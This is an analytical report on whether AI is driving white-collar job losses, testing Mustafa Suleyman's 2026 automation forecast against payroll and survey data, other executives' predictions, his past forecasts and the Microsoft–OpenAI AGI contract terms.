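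AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report* that employers announced 692,510 cuts through November, down 41% from a year earlier, with government cuts down 92%. Had the total stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have been 12% of it. American employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so even if AI caused every cut attributed to it, those cuts would be less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals over the same period.

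The monthly figures vary too much to reflect the spread of a technology. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. Much of the increase may come from Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio. In November it announced plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by the end of the decade. It gave AI as one reason, according to Human Resources Director. Announced cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026, which suggests that Challenger counted the whole plan at once, although some of those people will keep their jobs for years. Product supply covers factories and logistics, so many of the jobs are probably not white-collar.

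Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors would rather hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. A firm may also cut staff to pay for data centres or software licences, and can then truthfully mention AI in the announcement even though AI has not taken over anyone's tasks. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that AI was not replacing workers "en masse" in the data she sees.

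Companies also have reasons to play down AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive who blames AI may frighten the remaining staff and attract politicians' attention, so "restructuring" is a safer explanation. More importantly, a firm can reduce its workforce without announcing anything, by not replacing people who leave or by hiring five graduates instead of ten. Challenger's count misses these reductions, and the payroll data suggest that they account for most of the change.

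### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% at the firms Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

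1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

The same measure was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones, which headlines about a "19% drop" tend to obscure.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%. Firms were hiring fewer young workers rather than dismissing those they had, since people were leaving or losing exposed jobs less often than before. Base pay hardly changed, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of these jobs.

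Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of extra automated use. This effect shrank steadily with age, possibly because AI is good at what graduates learn from textbooks and worse at what people pick up through years of practice. In occupations where people mostly worked with Claude, employment was flat or rising.

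Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be small next to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. The gap of 21 percentage points therefore amounts to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2% of all the jobs at these firms, so overall figures can be healthy despite a large change for young people. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas similarly found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and only a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate.

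Other sources mostly agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. Anthropic estimated that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14% from its 2022 level, though the result was barely statistically significant. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared exposed with less exposed jobs among young workers, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. The result was about −13% in the national household survey, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that highly exposed firms in Britain had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts.

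The payroll data differ most from the American Community Survey, a much larger government household survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data and 2 in the survey, which could be due to chance. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where most lawyers and accountants work, the two sources nearly match, at 23 and 21 points. The payroll study may therefore exaggerate the problem for young Americans in general but not for those in the kinds of firm Suleyman was talking about.

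### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes or AI

In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. Several other things happened at about the same time as ChatGPT's release.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and costlier borrowing makes firms reluctant to hire. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have proposed this as an alternative explanation. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have widened the gap in the other direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that allowing for interest rates barely changed their estimate. However, their measure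 of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, which makes the test less conclusive. The timing is perhaps better evidence, because the gap kept growing as rates levelled off and then fell.

The gap does not seem to come mainly from technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, their estimate of the gap was essentially unchanged. Excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

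The pandemic boom went beyond technology. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. Over-hiring doesn't explain the other 17 very well, because firms that had just hired too many people would have stopped cutting back once they returned to normal.

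The tax explanation is that a change to Section 174 of the American tax code made programmers more expensive in the short run. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software development, over several years instead of taking it in the year they spent the money. This could explain a fall in software hiring but hardly one in customer service, and the gap remains when technology firms are excluded. Congress also restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the shortfall widened from 15% to 19% over the next 11 months.

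Remote work and education are harder to rule out as explanations for the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link became much weaker once they accounted for working from home, perhaps because juniors are harder to train remotely. In the payroll data, remote work explained much less, and the main alternative explanation was the share of graduates in each occupation.

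| What the estimate allows for | Gap for ages 22–25, most against least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

With all three included, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the true gap could be zero. The estimated gap shrinks when education is included. The smaller figure is better if graduates are less prepared for work because they missed part of their education in the pandemic, or if employers want fewer graduates for some reason unrelated to AI. But if AI substitutes for the knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. We can't use statistical adjustment to tell which explanation is right, because hardly any occupations have many graduates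 and little exposure to AI. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has a graduate share above 35%.

In occupations where under 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so a problem with graduates can't fully explain the decline in exposed jobs. In occupations where over 70% have degrees, which include much of the work Suleyman named, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. This makes AI's part in graduates' troubles there harder to establish.

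Another theory is that hiring has slowed everywhere. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which people with jobs keep them and newcomers struggle to find one. Even without AI, a hiring slowdown would hurt young people in exposed occupations most, since more of them start work after university. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

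The decline also started early. A US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026) found that early-career hiring in exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT was released, when few firms could have automated anything with it. Other researchers have found that the decline began before the release. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the widening since 2025 than of the original dip. By then the tools were far better, interest rates were no longer rising and the tax change had been reversed.

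### Firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied actual chatbot use in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of monthly pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, legal professionals and marketing professionals. They compared changes in pay and hours between people who used chatbots and similar people who didn't, then made the same comparison for workplaces.

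A study of Danish workers found no effect on earnings or hours in either of its comparisons. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. It found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains, and no significant effect in any single occupation. Young people's employment in exposed jobs had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

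That is the best evidence against blaming AI for the gap. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, the firms using them should have cut back first. But employment figures are a poor measure of changes in tasks, because 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work. Some had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Their recorded hours would be the same whether AI had taken over a tenth of their old work or none of it.

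But the records stop in December 2024, more than a year before Suleyman's interview, and the study is about chatbots. A firm whose AI agents reconcile its accounts has much more reason to hire fewer juniors than one whose staff use a chatbot to polish emails. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also miss effects on both groups. For example, a law firm without AI may hire fewer people because it is losing clients to a firm that has it, or stop recruiting because it expects to automate next year.

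In the United States, by contrast, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI had slowed their junior hiring. They identified adopters from job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt how well this captures actual use. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also differ in other ways, such as already moving towards senior technical staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't compare adopters with other firms because ADP hides the names of its clients. But they found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most.

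### Findings that would separate the causes

Repeating the Danish study with data from 2026 would probably do the most to show whether AI is reducing junior hiring. If workplaces that gave agents whole tasks had cut junior hiring more than similar workplaces that hadn't, and their output hadn't fallen, the difference would be hard to explain without AI. If junior hiring was still similar in both groups, AI would be a much less likely explanation.

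A few other results would help.

- A recovery in junior hiring after interest rates fall, with AI use still rising, would favour the interest-rate explanation. Up to June 2026 there was no sign of one.
- Poor schooling during the pandemic should matter less for each new group of graduates. If those who were children in 2020 and 2021 have just as much trouble finding work, schooling is not the main cause.
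- If remote work is to blame, juniors should do better at firms that have called everyone back to the office, even if those firms use a lot of AI.
- The tax change applied only in the United States. A similar pattern among young workers in Denmark and Britain already counts against it as a complete explanation, though the pandemic and rising interest rates affected all three countries.
- If AI is the cause, the gap should spread to older workers and to tasks that need more experience as agents improve. In June 2026 it had not.

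*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that in earlier comparison episodes, employment in the exposed jobs fell for younger and older workers alike. This time the estimate is negative for younger workers and positive, though imprecise, for older ones. Ordinary downturns don't usually spare experienced workers to this extent, so the pattern fits AI somewhat better, but it also fits a market where firms keep their existing workers and hire nobody.

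### The four occupations and recent graduates

Employment data for the four occupations Suleyman named are of limited use so far, because detailed official counts come out slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put employment in 2024 at roughly 865,000 lawyers, 1.6 million accountants and auditors, 1 million project management specialists, and 1.4 million marketing managers and market research analysts. These figures predate the forecast, so they are only a baseline for later comparison.

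The bureau projected that all of these occupations would grow by 2034. Anthropic found that the bureau's growth projections were 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. That effect is much smaller than anything Suleyman described, but the projections are weak evidence against him because the bureau's past projections have added little to what anyone could have learned by extending the existing trend.

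Large changes would be easy to see against that baseline. If AI halved the hours that legal work takes and clients bought only slightly more of it as prices fell, the number of lawyers would fall by the 29% calculated earlier, or about 250,000. A fall of 2% or 3% would be hard to distinguish from survey error or a slow year for company mergers. The household survey is too small to track narrow groups such as 24-year-old accountants well, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found its figures for such groups very noisy.

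The exposure studies also provide only limited evidence about the four professions. On Eloundou and colleagues' measure, lawyers and financial managers have relatively low exposure for office jobs, while bookkeeping and auditing clerks have relatively high exposure. If fewer lawyers were employed, the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs might therefore not widen, and could even narrow. The Danish study is the most direct evidence on the professions. It covers all but project managers and shows no effect on pay or hours up to the end of 2024.

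Freelance work may show the effects of AI earlier than employment does, because clients often hire freelancers for a single task. A marketing department can stop buying product descriptions from a freelancer much faster than it can decide that it needs one fewer employee. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Demand for freelance writing and translation later fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

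*Class of 2026*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, used survey data up to March 2026 and found job growth in the occupations that young graduates tend to enter. But it also discusses concern about underemployment, where a graduate takes a job that doesn't normally require a degree. A law graduate who can't find a trainee post and works in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to university usually isn't counted as unemployed. Unemployment among young people in occupations exposed to AI could therefore stay flat, as Anthropic found it had, even if firms were giving AI much of the work that trainees used to do.

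## Other forecasts, by Suleyman and by other executives

Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, while other technology executives have warned about entry-level jobs, all jobs or, in one case, a job title. Newspapers often report these predictions together, as though the executives all expected the same thing. Suleyman has also made several other forecasts since 2023, and the dates he gave for a few of them have now arrived.

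### What each executive forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast about office jobs in May 2025. He thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*. He also expected unemployment to rise to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

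A few weeks later Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, went further and told the Aspen Ideas Festival that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States, but he didn't say when. Elon Musk included physical work in his forecast when he told a US-Saudi investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and Suleyman's boss, distinguished tasks from jobs a year before Suleyman did. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that AI could probably automate today's knowledge work, but that knowledge workers would move on to new kinds of knowledge work.

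Other executives expect much smaller job losses. Fortune (2025) presented the view of Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the opposite of Amodei's. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that higher productivity would lead to job losses only if the world ran out of ideas. In Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong*, Manyika, a senior vice president at Google who used to run the McKinsey Global Institute, said he thought AI could automate well over half of all tasks, but that fewer than 10% of occupations consisted almost entirely of such tasks.

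Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that the title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of 2026. But he also predicted that 100 times more people would write code, or direct agents that write it.

| Speaker | Date | What he forecast | Window | Status in early December 2026 |
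|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella | February 2025 | AI could automate today's knowledge tasks, and workers would move to new ones | None | Too vague to score |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment at 10% to 20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open, with unemployment near 4% |
| Farley | Mid-2025 | AI will replace half of all American white-collar workers | None | Can't fail without a date |
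| Huang | July 2025 | No overall job loss unless people run out of ideas | None | Fits total employment so far |
| Musk | November 2025 | All work becomes optional | 2035 to 2045 | Open |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | By August 2027 | Open |
| Altman | May 2026 | None: he said he had expected more entry-level losses by then | None | Nothing to score |
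| Manyika | About May 2026 | AI could do nearly all the tasks in at most about 10% of occupations | Next decade | Open |
| Cherny | About May 2026 | "Software engineer" starts to go as a title, and far more people make software | End of 2026 for the title, none for the rest | Nearly due, but vague |

### Forecasts that only seem to agree

Amodei's forecast is about jobs and Suleyman's is about tasks, so although they sound alike, either could be right without the other. If accounting firms automate most of their tasks but keep all their staff, Suleyman will be right and Amodei wrong. If the firms instead stop hiring trainees and have senior accountants check everything the AI produces, Amodei could be right and Suleyman wrong.

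Amodei and Farley both said "half", but Amodei meant half of entry-level white-collar jobs and Farley meant half of all white-collar jobs. If a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level, Amodei's forecast covers one white-collar job in eight. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption that Anthropic set out in September 2026. At the worst level, one white-collar job in five could go within four years. That would match Amodei's forecast in size only if 40% of white-collar jobs were entry-level. It is also a scenario, so Anthropic isn't necessarily predicting it.

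The two parts of Amodei's forecast are hard to reconcile. In the ADP payroll data, people aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI held at most 5.7% of all jobs in late 2022. If half of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 7%. AI would have to put twice as many people out of work for unemployment to reach even 10%. Either Amodei was counting many people over 25 as "entry-level", or he expected the losses to spread to more senior staff.

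Manyika's disagreement with Suleyman, by contrast, may be only apparent. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, told Manyika that Suleyman expected "all white-collar work" to be automatable within 18 months, which overstates the forecast. Manyika offered to bet against anyone who says that 50% of jobs will go within two years. He added that people had predicted that two years earlier and that their time was up. But Amodei's forecast was only a year old, covered entry-level office jobs and allowed up to five years, and Suleyman's was about tasks rather than jobs. Manyika could therefore win his bet without proving either forecast wrong.

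Manyika counts an occupation as automatable only if AI could do about 90% of its tasks. He expects few occupations to reach that threshold because tasks depend on one another, much as in the O-ring model. If AI took over 60% of the tasks in every office occupation, he and Suleyman would both be right, because most tasks would be automated but no occupation would have reached 90%.

Cherny's job shows how the two views can both be true. He said that typing code once took perhaps half his day, and that he had not written any for more than six months. AI has therefore taken over roughly half of his old work, but he is still employed and his team is constantly short of good engineers.

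Opinions about AI's ability don't predict opinions about jobs very well either. Huang, who declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, is among those who expect the least job loss. Evidence from a single company can also conflict. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon planned to hire 11,000 interns and recent graduates that year, and that it employed more software developers than two years earlier. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AI to shrink parts of the corporate workforce, and Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in 2025, about 4% of its corporate workforce. A hiring plan is better evidence than a speech because it costs money, though interns usually leave after a few months.

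### Amodei's forecast after May 2025

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By March he was avoiding specific numbers, according to Fortune (2026), and writing about "unusually painful" disruption instead. In May he sounded more optimistic, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive.

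That keeps everyone employed only if customers buy ten times as much when prices fall, and in many professions nobody knows whether they would.

In June, Amodei returned to his warning in a policy essay, writing that large, lasting job losses might be inherent to AI because it replicates human thinking so widely. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) summarised his proposals. To slow the losses, he suggested wage insurance, tax breaks for firms that keep their staff and subsidies for training. If demand for human work fell permanently, he wanted governments to tax AI companies or capital gains and pay everyone a basic income.

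Six weeks later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that "we don't see significant impact" from AI on the American labour market. He also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. That year ends in July 2027, just before Suleyman's deadline, and both forecasts could be right.

In November 2026 several outlets reported what looked like a new warning from Amodei. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, quoted a Fox News interview and dated it to 19 May 2026. But Nairametrics (2026) had printed the same remarks on 20 April, so the interview must be older. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, repeated much the same warning on 25 November. Amodei's words were milder than the headlines. He said he "would not be surprised" if big effects started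 to appear in one to five years. Ishtiaque's headline also left out "entry-level", which the article kept.

Amodei's remarks of December 2026 appear to be new. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported that he thought the risk to jobs might limit how fast companies introduce AI in the United States. According to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), he also wanted the industry to consider a global pause in AI development that every side could verify. He thought an agreement very unlikely but worth attempting, and opposed a pause by American companies alone. A deliberate slowdown could delay the automation Suleyman forecasts even if the technology was ready.

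### Why the tone softened in mid-2026

In May and June 2026, several executives sounded less alarming than before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an event at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in May that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Mousicos quoted him as saying that his "intuitions were just off". Suleyman gave his explanation about tasks and jobs a few weeks later.

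New evidence best explains Altman's change. He said that something he had expected hadn't happened, and he revised his view accordingly. He had been moving that way for some time. In February 2026, the month of Suleyman's interview, he had accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. Still, he was describing the past, and entry-level jobs could still disappear, but later than he first thought.

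Evidence is a weaker explanation for the others. Amodei had allowed up to five years and Suleyman up to 18 months, so healthy employment figures in May 2026 couldn't refute either forecast. The figures might reasonably have made both men less confident, but Suleyman told Nilay Patel that his beliefs had not changed.

Public hostility had grown. Fox News' *Extra* discussed viral videos of graduates booing commencement speakers over AI, and Newton cited a finding that 70% of Americans opposed the construction of data centres in their communities. Manyika thought the industry was partly to blame because it had talked about wiping out half of all jobs, which he said was scaring everybody for no good reason. Senator Mark Warner had also given executives reasons to temper their public comments. All this gave them a motive to speak more gently, whatever they believed, but it doesn't show that they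 acted on that motive.

Business Insider suggested a more specific motive, which IT之家 repeated: the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A calmer message might reassure politicians and investors before a listing. But a listing could also give companies a reason to predict more automation, because an AI company that can replace a large share of the world's paid work looks more valuable than one that helps people write emails. Amodei's essay on lasting job losses also doesn't fit this explanation, since it came out while Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list.

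Some of the apparent change came from correcting misreadings. Cherny had become known for saying that coding was "solved", but he told Newton his full claim was that it was solved for the kinds of coding he does, on fairly small and new programs. He agreed that models still made mistakes on the huge, complicated programs of customers such as NASA. Mousicos overstated Amodei's forecast, writing that he had predicted AI could wipe out "all white-collar jobs". Readers who believed that would mistake an accurate restatement of the forecast for a retreat.

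This explanation is only partly convincing in Suleyman's case, because a misreading would not explain why he made the tasks sound more menial in June than in February.

The softer tone didn't last across the industry either. Amodei's essay came out in June. In August, Newton (2026) interviewed Clara Shih, who had left Meta, for *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*. Shih expected AI to displace the first few rungs of the career ladder soon. Anthropic's scenarios followed in September.

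### Suleyman's own record

Suleyman's earlier forecasts are a better guide to his February forecast than other people's forecasts. Some of his have no firm date, and those about his modern Turing test have not been resolved yet. The rest are a small sample, but they suggest where he tends to go wrong.

| Date of forecast | What he forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Developers would largely eliminate hallucinations | None | Partly right |
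| January 2024 | AI would augment people for about two decades but replace labour in the long term | 2040s | Open |
| 2024 | Agents would act reliably, with about 99% accuracy | 2026 | Right on autonomy, doubtful on reliability |
| November 2025 | AI would probably reach human level at most tasks | November 2030 | Open, but already true on some tests |
| December 2025 | Agents that shop for their users would work | June 2026 to June 2027 | Mostly right |

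In January 2024 Suleyman told CNBC at Davos that AI systems were "fundamentally labor replacing tools" if left entirely to the market. In the same interview, he said he expected them to make people smarter and more productive "for the next couple decades" (Daniel, 2024, *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool*). Two years later he expected full automation of most professional tasks within 18 months, much sooner than his Davos remarks had suggested. The two forecasts are compatible if automating tasks makes the person who keeps the job more productive, which is roughly what he argued in June 2026.

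Later in 2024 he predicted that AI would act mostly autonomously within two years. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* reported that he wanted accuracy to rise from about 80% to 99% and thought this would take a GPT-6-class model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, roughly when he had expected such a model. He was also right that agents would work through long tasks without constant instructions.

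Whether they are reliable enough depends on what the 99% measures. On CoworkerBench, the test of a simulated working day, the best agent of November 2026 passed only 68% of single runs. But Suleyman was talking about individual actions, where the model has to turn a request into exactly the right command. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and a task takes 38 actions, it will complete the task without a mistake about 68% of the time:

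0.99^38 ≈ 0.68

He may therefore have been right about individual actions while agents remained unreliable at whole tasks, which are what an employer pays for. He also chose an unfortunate example in legal research, which he thought was a promising early use because it could tolerate some inaccuracy. About a year earlier, a New York judge had fined lawyers for filing invented cases.

Suleyman's claim about hallucinations has a similar history. In November 2025 he recalled predicting in his book that they would be largely gone, and said that "pretty much they are", according to The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025). That was premature, since a year later some leading models still averaged more than one serious fabrication every two tasks on Harvey's legal test.

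Suleyman's forecast about shopping was more accurate. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that agents that buy things for their users would work in six months, 12 months or, at worst, 18. He also thought it "highly likely" that his interviewer could buy her presents through one by the following Christmas. By about May 2026, Cherny had used Claude Cowork to book eight flights and five hotels in one go. It worked for a couple of hours and made one mistake, booking a hotel room at around $5,000 a night. So agents could shop within six months, as Suleyman hoped, but a careful user would still check the purchases.

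Suleyman has been roughly right about when AI would become able to do something, but too optimistic about when people could rely on it. That is a serious weakness in a forecast of full automation, which depends on reliability. These few forecasts are not enough to calculate how late he usually is.

His date for human-level AI has also changed a lot within months. In November 2025 he thought human-level performance at most tasks was "quite likely in the next five years", but declined to say all knowledge tasks. In December he told Bloomberg that machines would be better than people at most work within 20 or 30 years, though perhaps much sooner. In February he said 12 to 18 months for most white-collar tasks. These claims differ in scope, since "most work" includes plumbing and nursing. Even so, his deadline for office tasks came forward by more than three years in three months. The rapid improvement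 in office agents that winter may explain the change, but a forecaster whose dates move that fast is probably very uncertain about all of them.

### The December 2026 restatement

At a conference in San Francisco on 7 December 2026, Suleyman told Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks". Lichtenberg called this a "slightly roomier" forecast than February's. Its date was later, and its wording also differed.

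| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many tasks | "Most, if not all" for performance, "most" for automation | "Many, if not most" |
| Which tasks | "Professional tasks" | "Digital knowledge work tasks" |
| Standard | "Human-level performance" | "Exceed human-level performance" |
| Automation | "Fully automated by an AI" | Not mentioned |
| Date | 12 to 18 months, so by August 2027 | "Likely in '27, but certainly by '28" |

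The standard is the only part of the forecast that became harder to meet, because AI must now beat professionals instead of equalling them. The number of tasks fell considerably, from "most, if not all", which means at least more than half, to "many", which could mean a fifth. "Digital knowledge work" is also narrower than "professional tasks", which could include a surgeon's operations, but he probably meant digital work in February too, since he was describing people who sit at a computer.

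If "certainly by '28" means by the end of 2028, the new deadline is nearly 17 months later than the one he gave in February. It isn't quite a postponement, because the February deadline was for full automation and the December one was for performance. If he only ever meant performance, the new date is a delay. If his words are taken literally, he left the February forecast in place and added an easier one.

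The new forecast may already have been true when he made it, since it covered only "many" digital tasks and leading models had already passed human level on GDPval. On stricter tests, such as Harvey's, the models still usually left something out, so whether the forecast is judged correct will depend on which tasks and tests count. If AI beats lawyers at most of their work in August 2027 but lawyers still read every page it writes, Suleyman's December forecast will have come true, but his February forecast of automation will not.

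## Microsoft's self-sufficiency from OpenAI

When Suleyman made his forecast, most of Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's models. In the same interview, he said that Microsoft had to achieve "true self-sufficiency". His forecast doesn't depend on self-sufficiency, because AI could automate most of an accountant's tasks by August 2027 no matter who trained the model, and Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032. Self-sufficiency affects how much control Microsoft would have over the technology if his forecast is right.

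### What Suleyman meant

Suleyman wanted Microsoft to have its own foundation models "at the absolute frontier", trained with "gigawatt-scale compute", according to OODA Loop. The fuller quotation in telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* also includes "some of the very best AI training team in the world". A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would run half a million chips if each drew two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Suleyman also wanted Microsoft to choose its own training data instead of inheriting another company's choices.

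Microsoft can become self-sufficient without breaking with OpenAI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties* described the aim as less dependence in the long term, while the two companies keep close financial and technical ties. On Decoder in June, Nilay Patel asked Suleyman whether Microsoft now felt free to be on its own. "Definitely not," Suleyman said, and he expected the partnership to run well past 2030. He objected to being "structurally dependent on a third party" indefinitely for what he thinks will be the most valuable technology ever.

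OpenAI had also become a competitor. It began as a research laboratory whose models Microsoft would turn into products, but it later sold ChatGPT to businesses, built data centres and designed a chip. Patel quoted a message, disclosed in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, in which Satya Nadella said he didn't want Microsoft to be Intel and OpenAI to be Microsoft. Intel made the processors in most Windows computers, but Microsoft owned the part customers cared about. According to Suleyman, Microsoft decided in early 2025 to train frontier models itself, but first had to renegotiate its contract with OpenAI.

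### AGI as a contract term

The obstacle was a clause about AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suleyman's forecast for office work is close to that definition, and lawyers could argue for years about whether it had been met.

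A later agreement, signed in 2023, replaced this definition with a financial one. According to Willison, citing a report in The Information, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, a total of about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure but has little to do with intelligence. A very popular product might meet the test without being able to do an accountant's job, and a system that could do every office job might fail it if competition kept prices low.

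TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, after which Microsoft risked losing access to later models. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself, and Fortune (2025) reported a cap on the computing power Microsoft could put into training. Microsoft therefore came closer to losing the results of OpenAI's research as that research advanced, and it could not build a full replacement in the meantime.

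### The agreement of October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI signed new terms on 28 October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) summarized. For Suleyman, the crucial change was that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would have to stay under limits on computing power. These limits were much higher than the capacity of the systems then training the leading models.

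Microsoft also became much less exposed to a declaration of AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products, which Microsoft (2025) had described in January as running through 2030, now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. These methods did not include the models' design or trained weights, so Microsoft could keep running a model after losing the right to see how OpenAI had developed it.

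When OpenAI restructured into a public benefit corporation, Microsoft's investment became a roughly 27% stake worth about $135 billion, which valued OpenAI at around $500 billion. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

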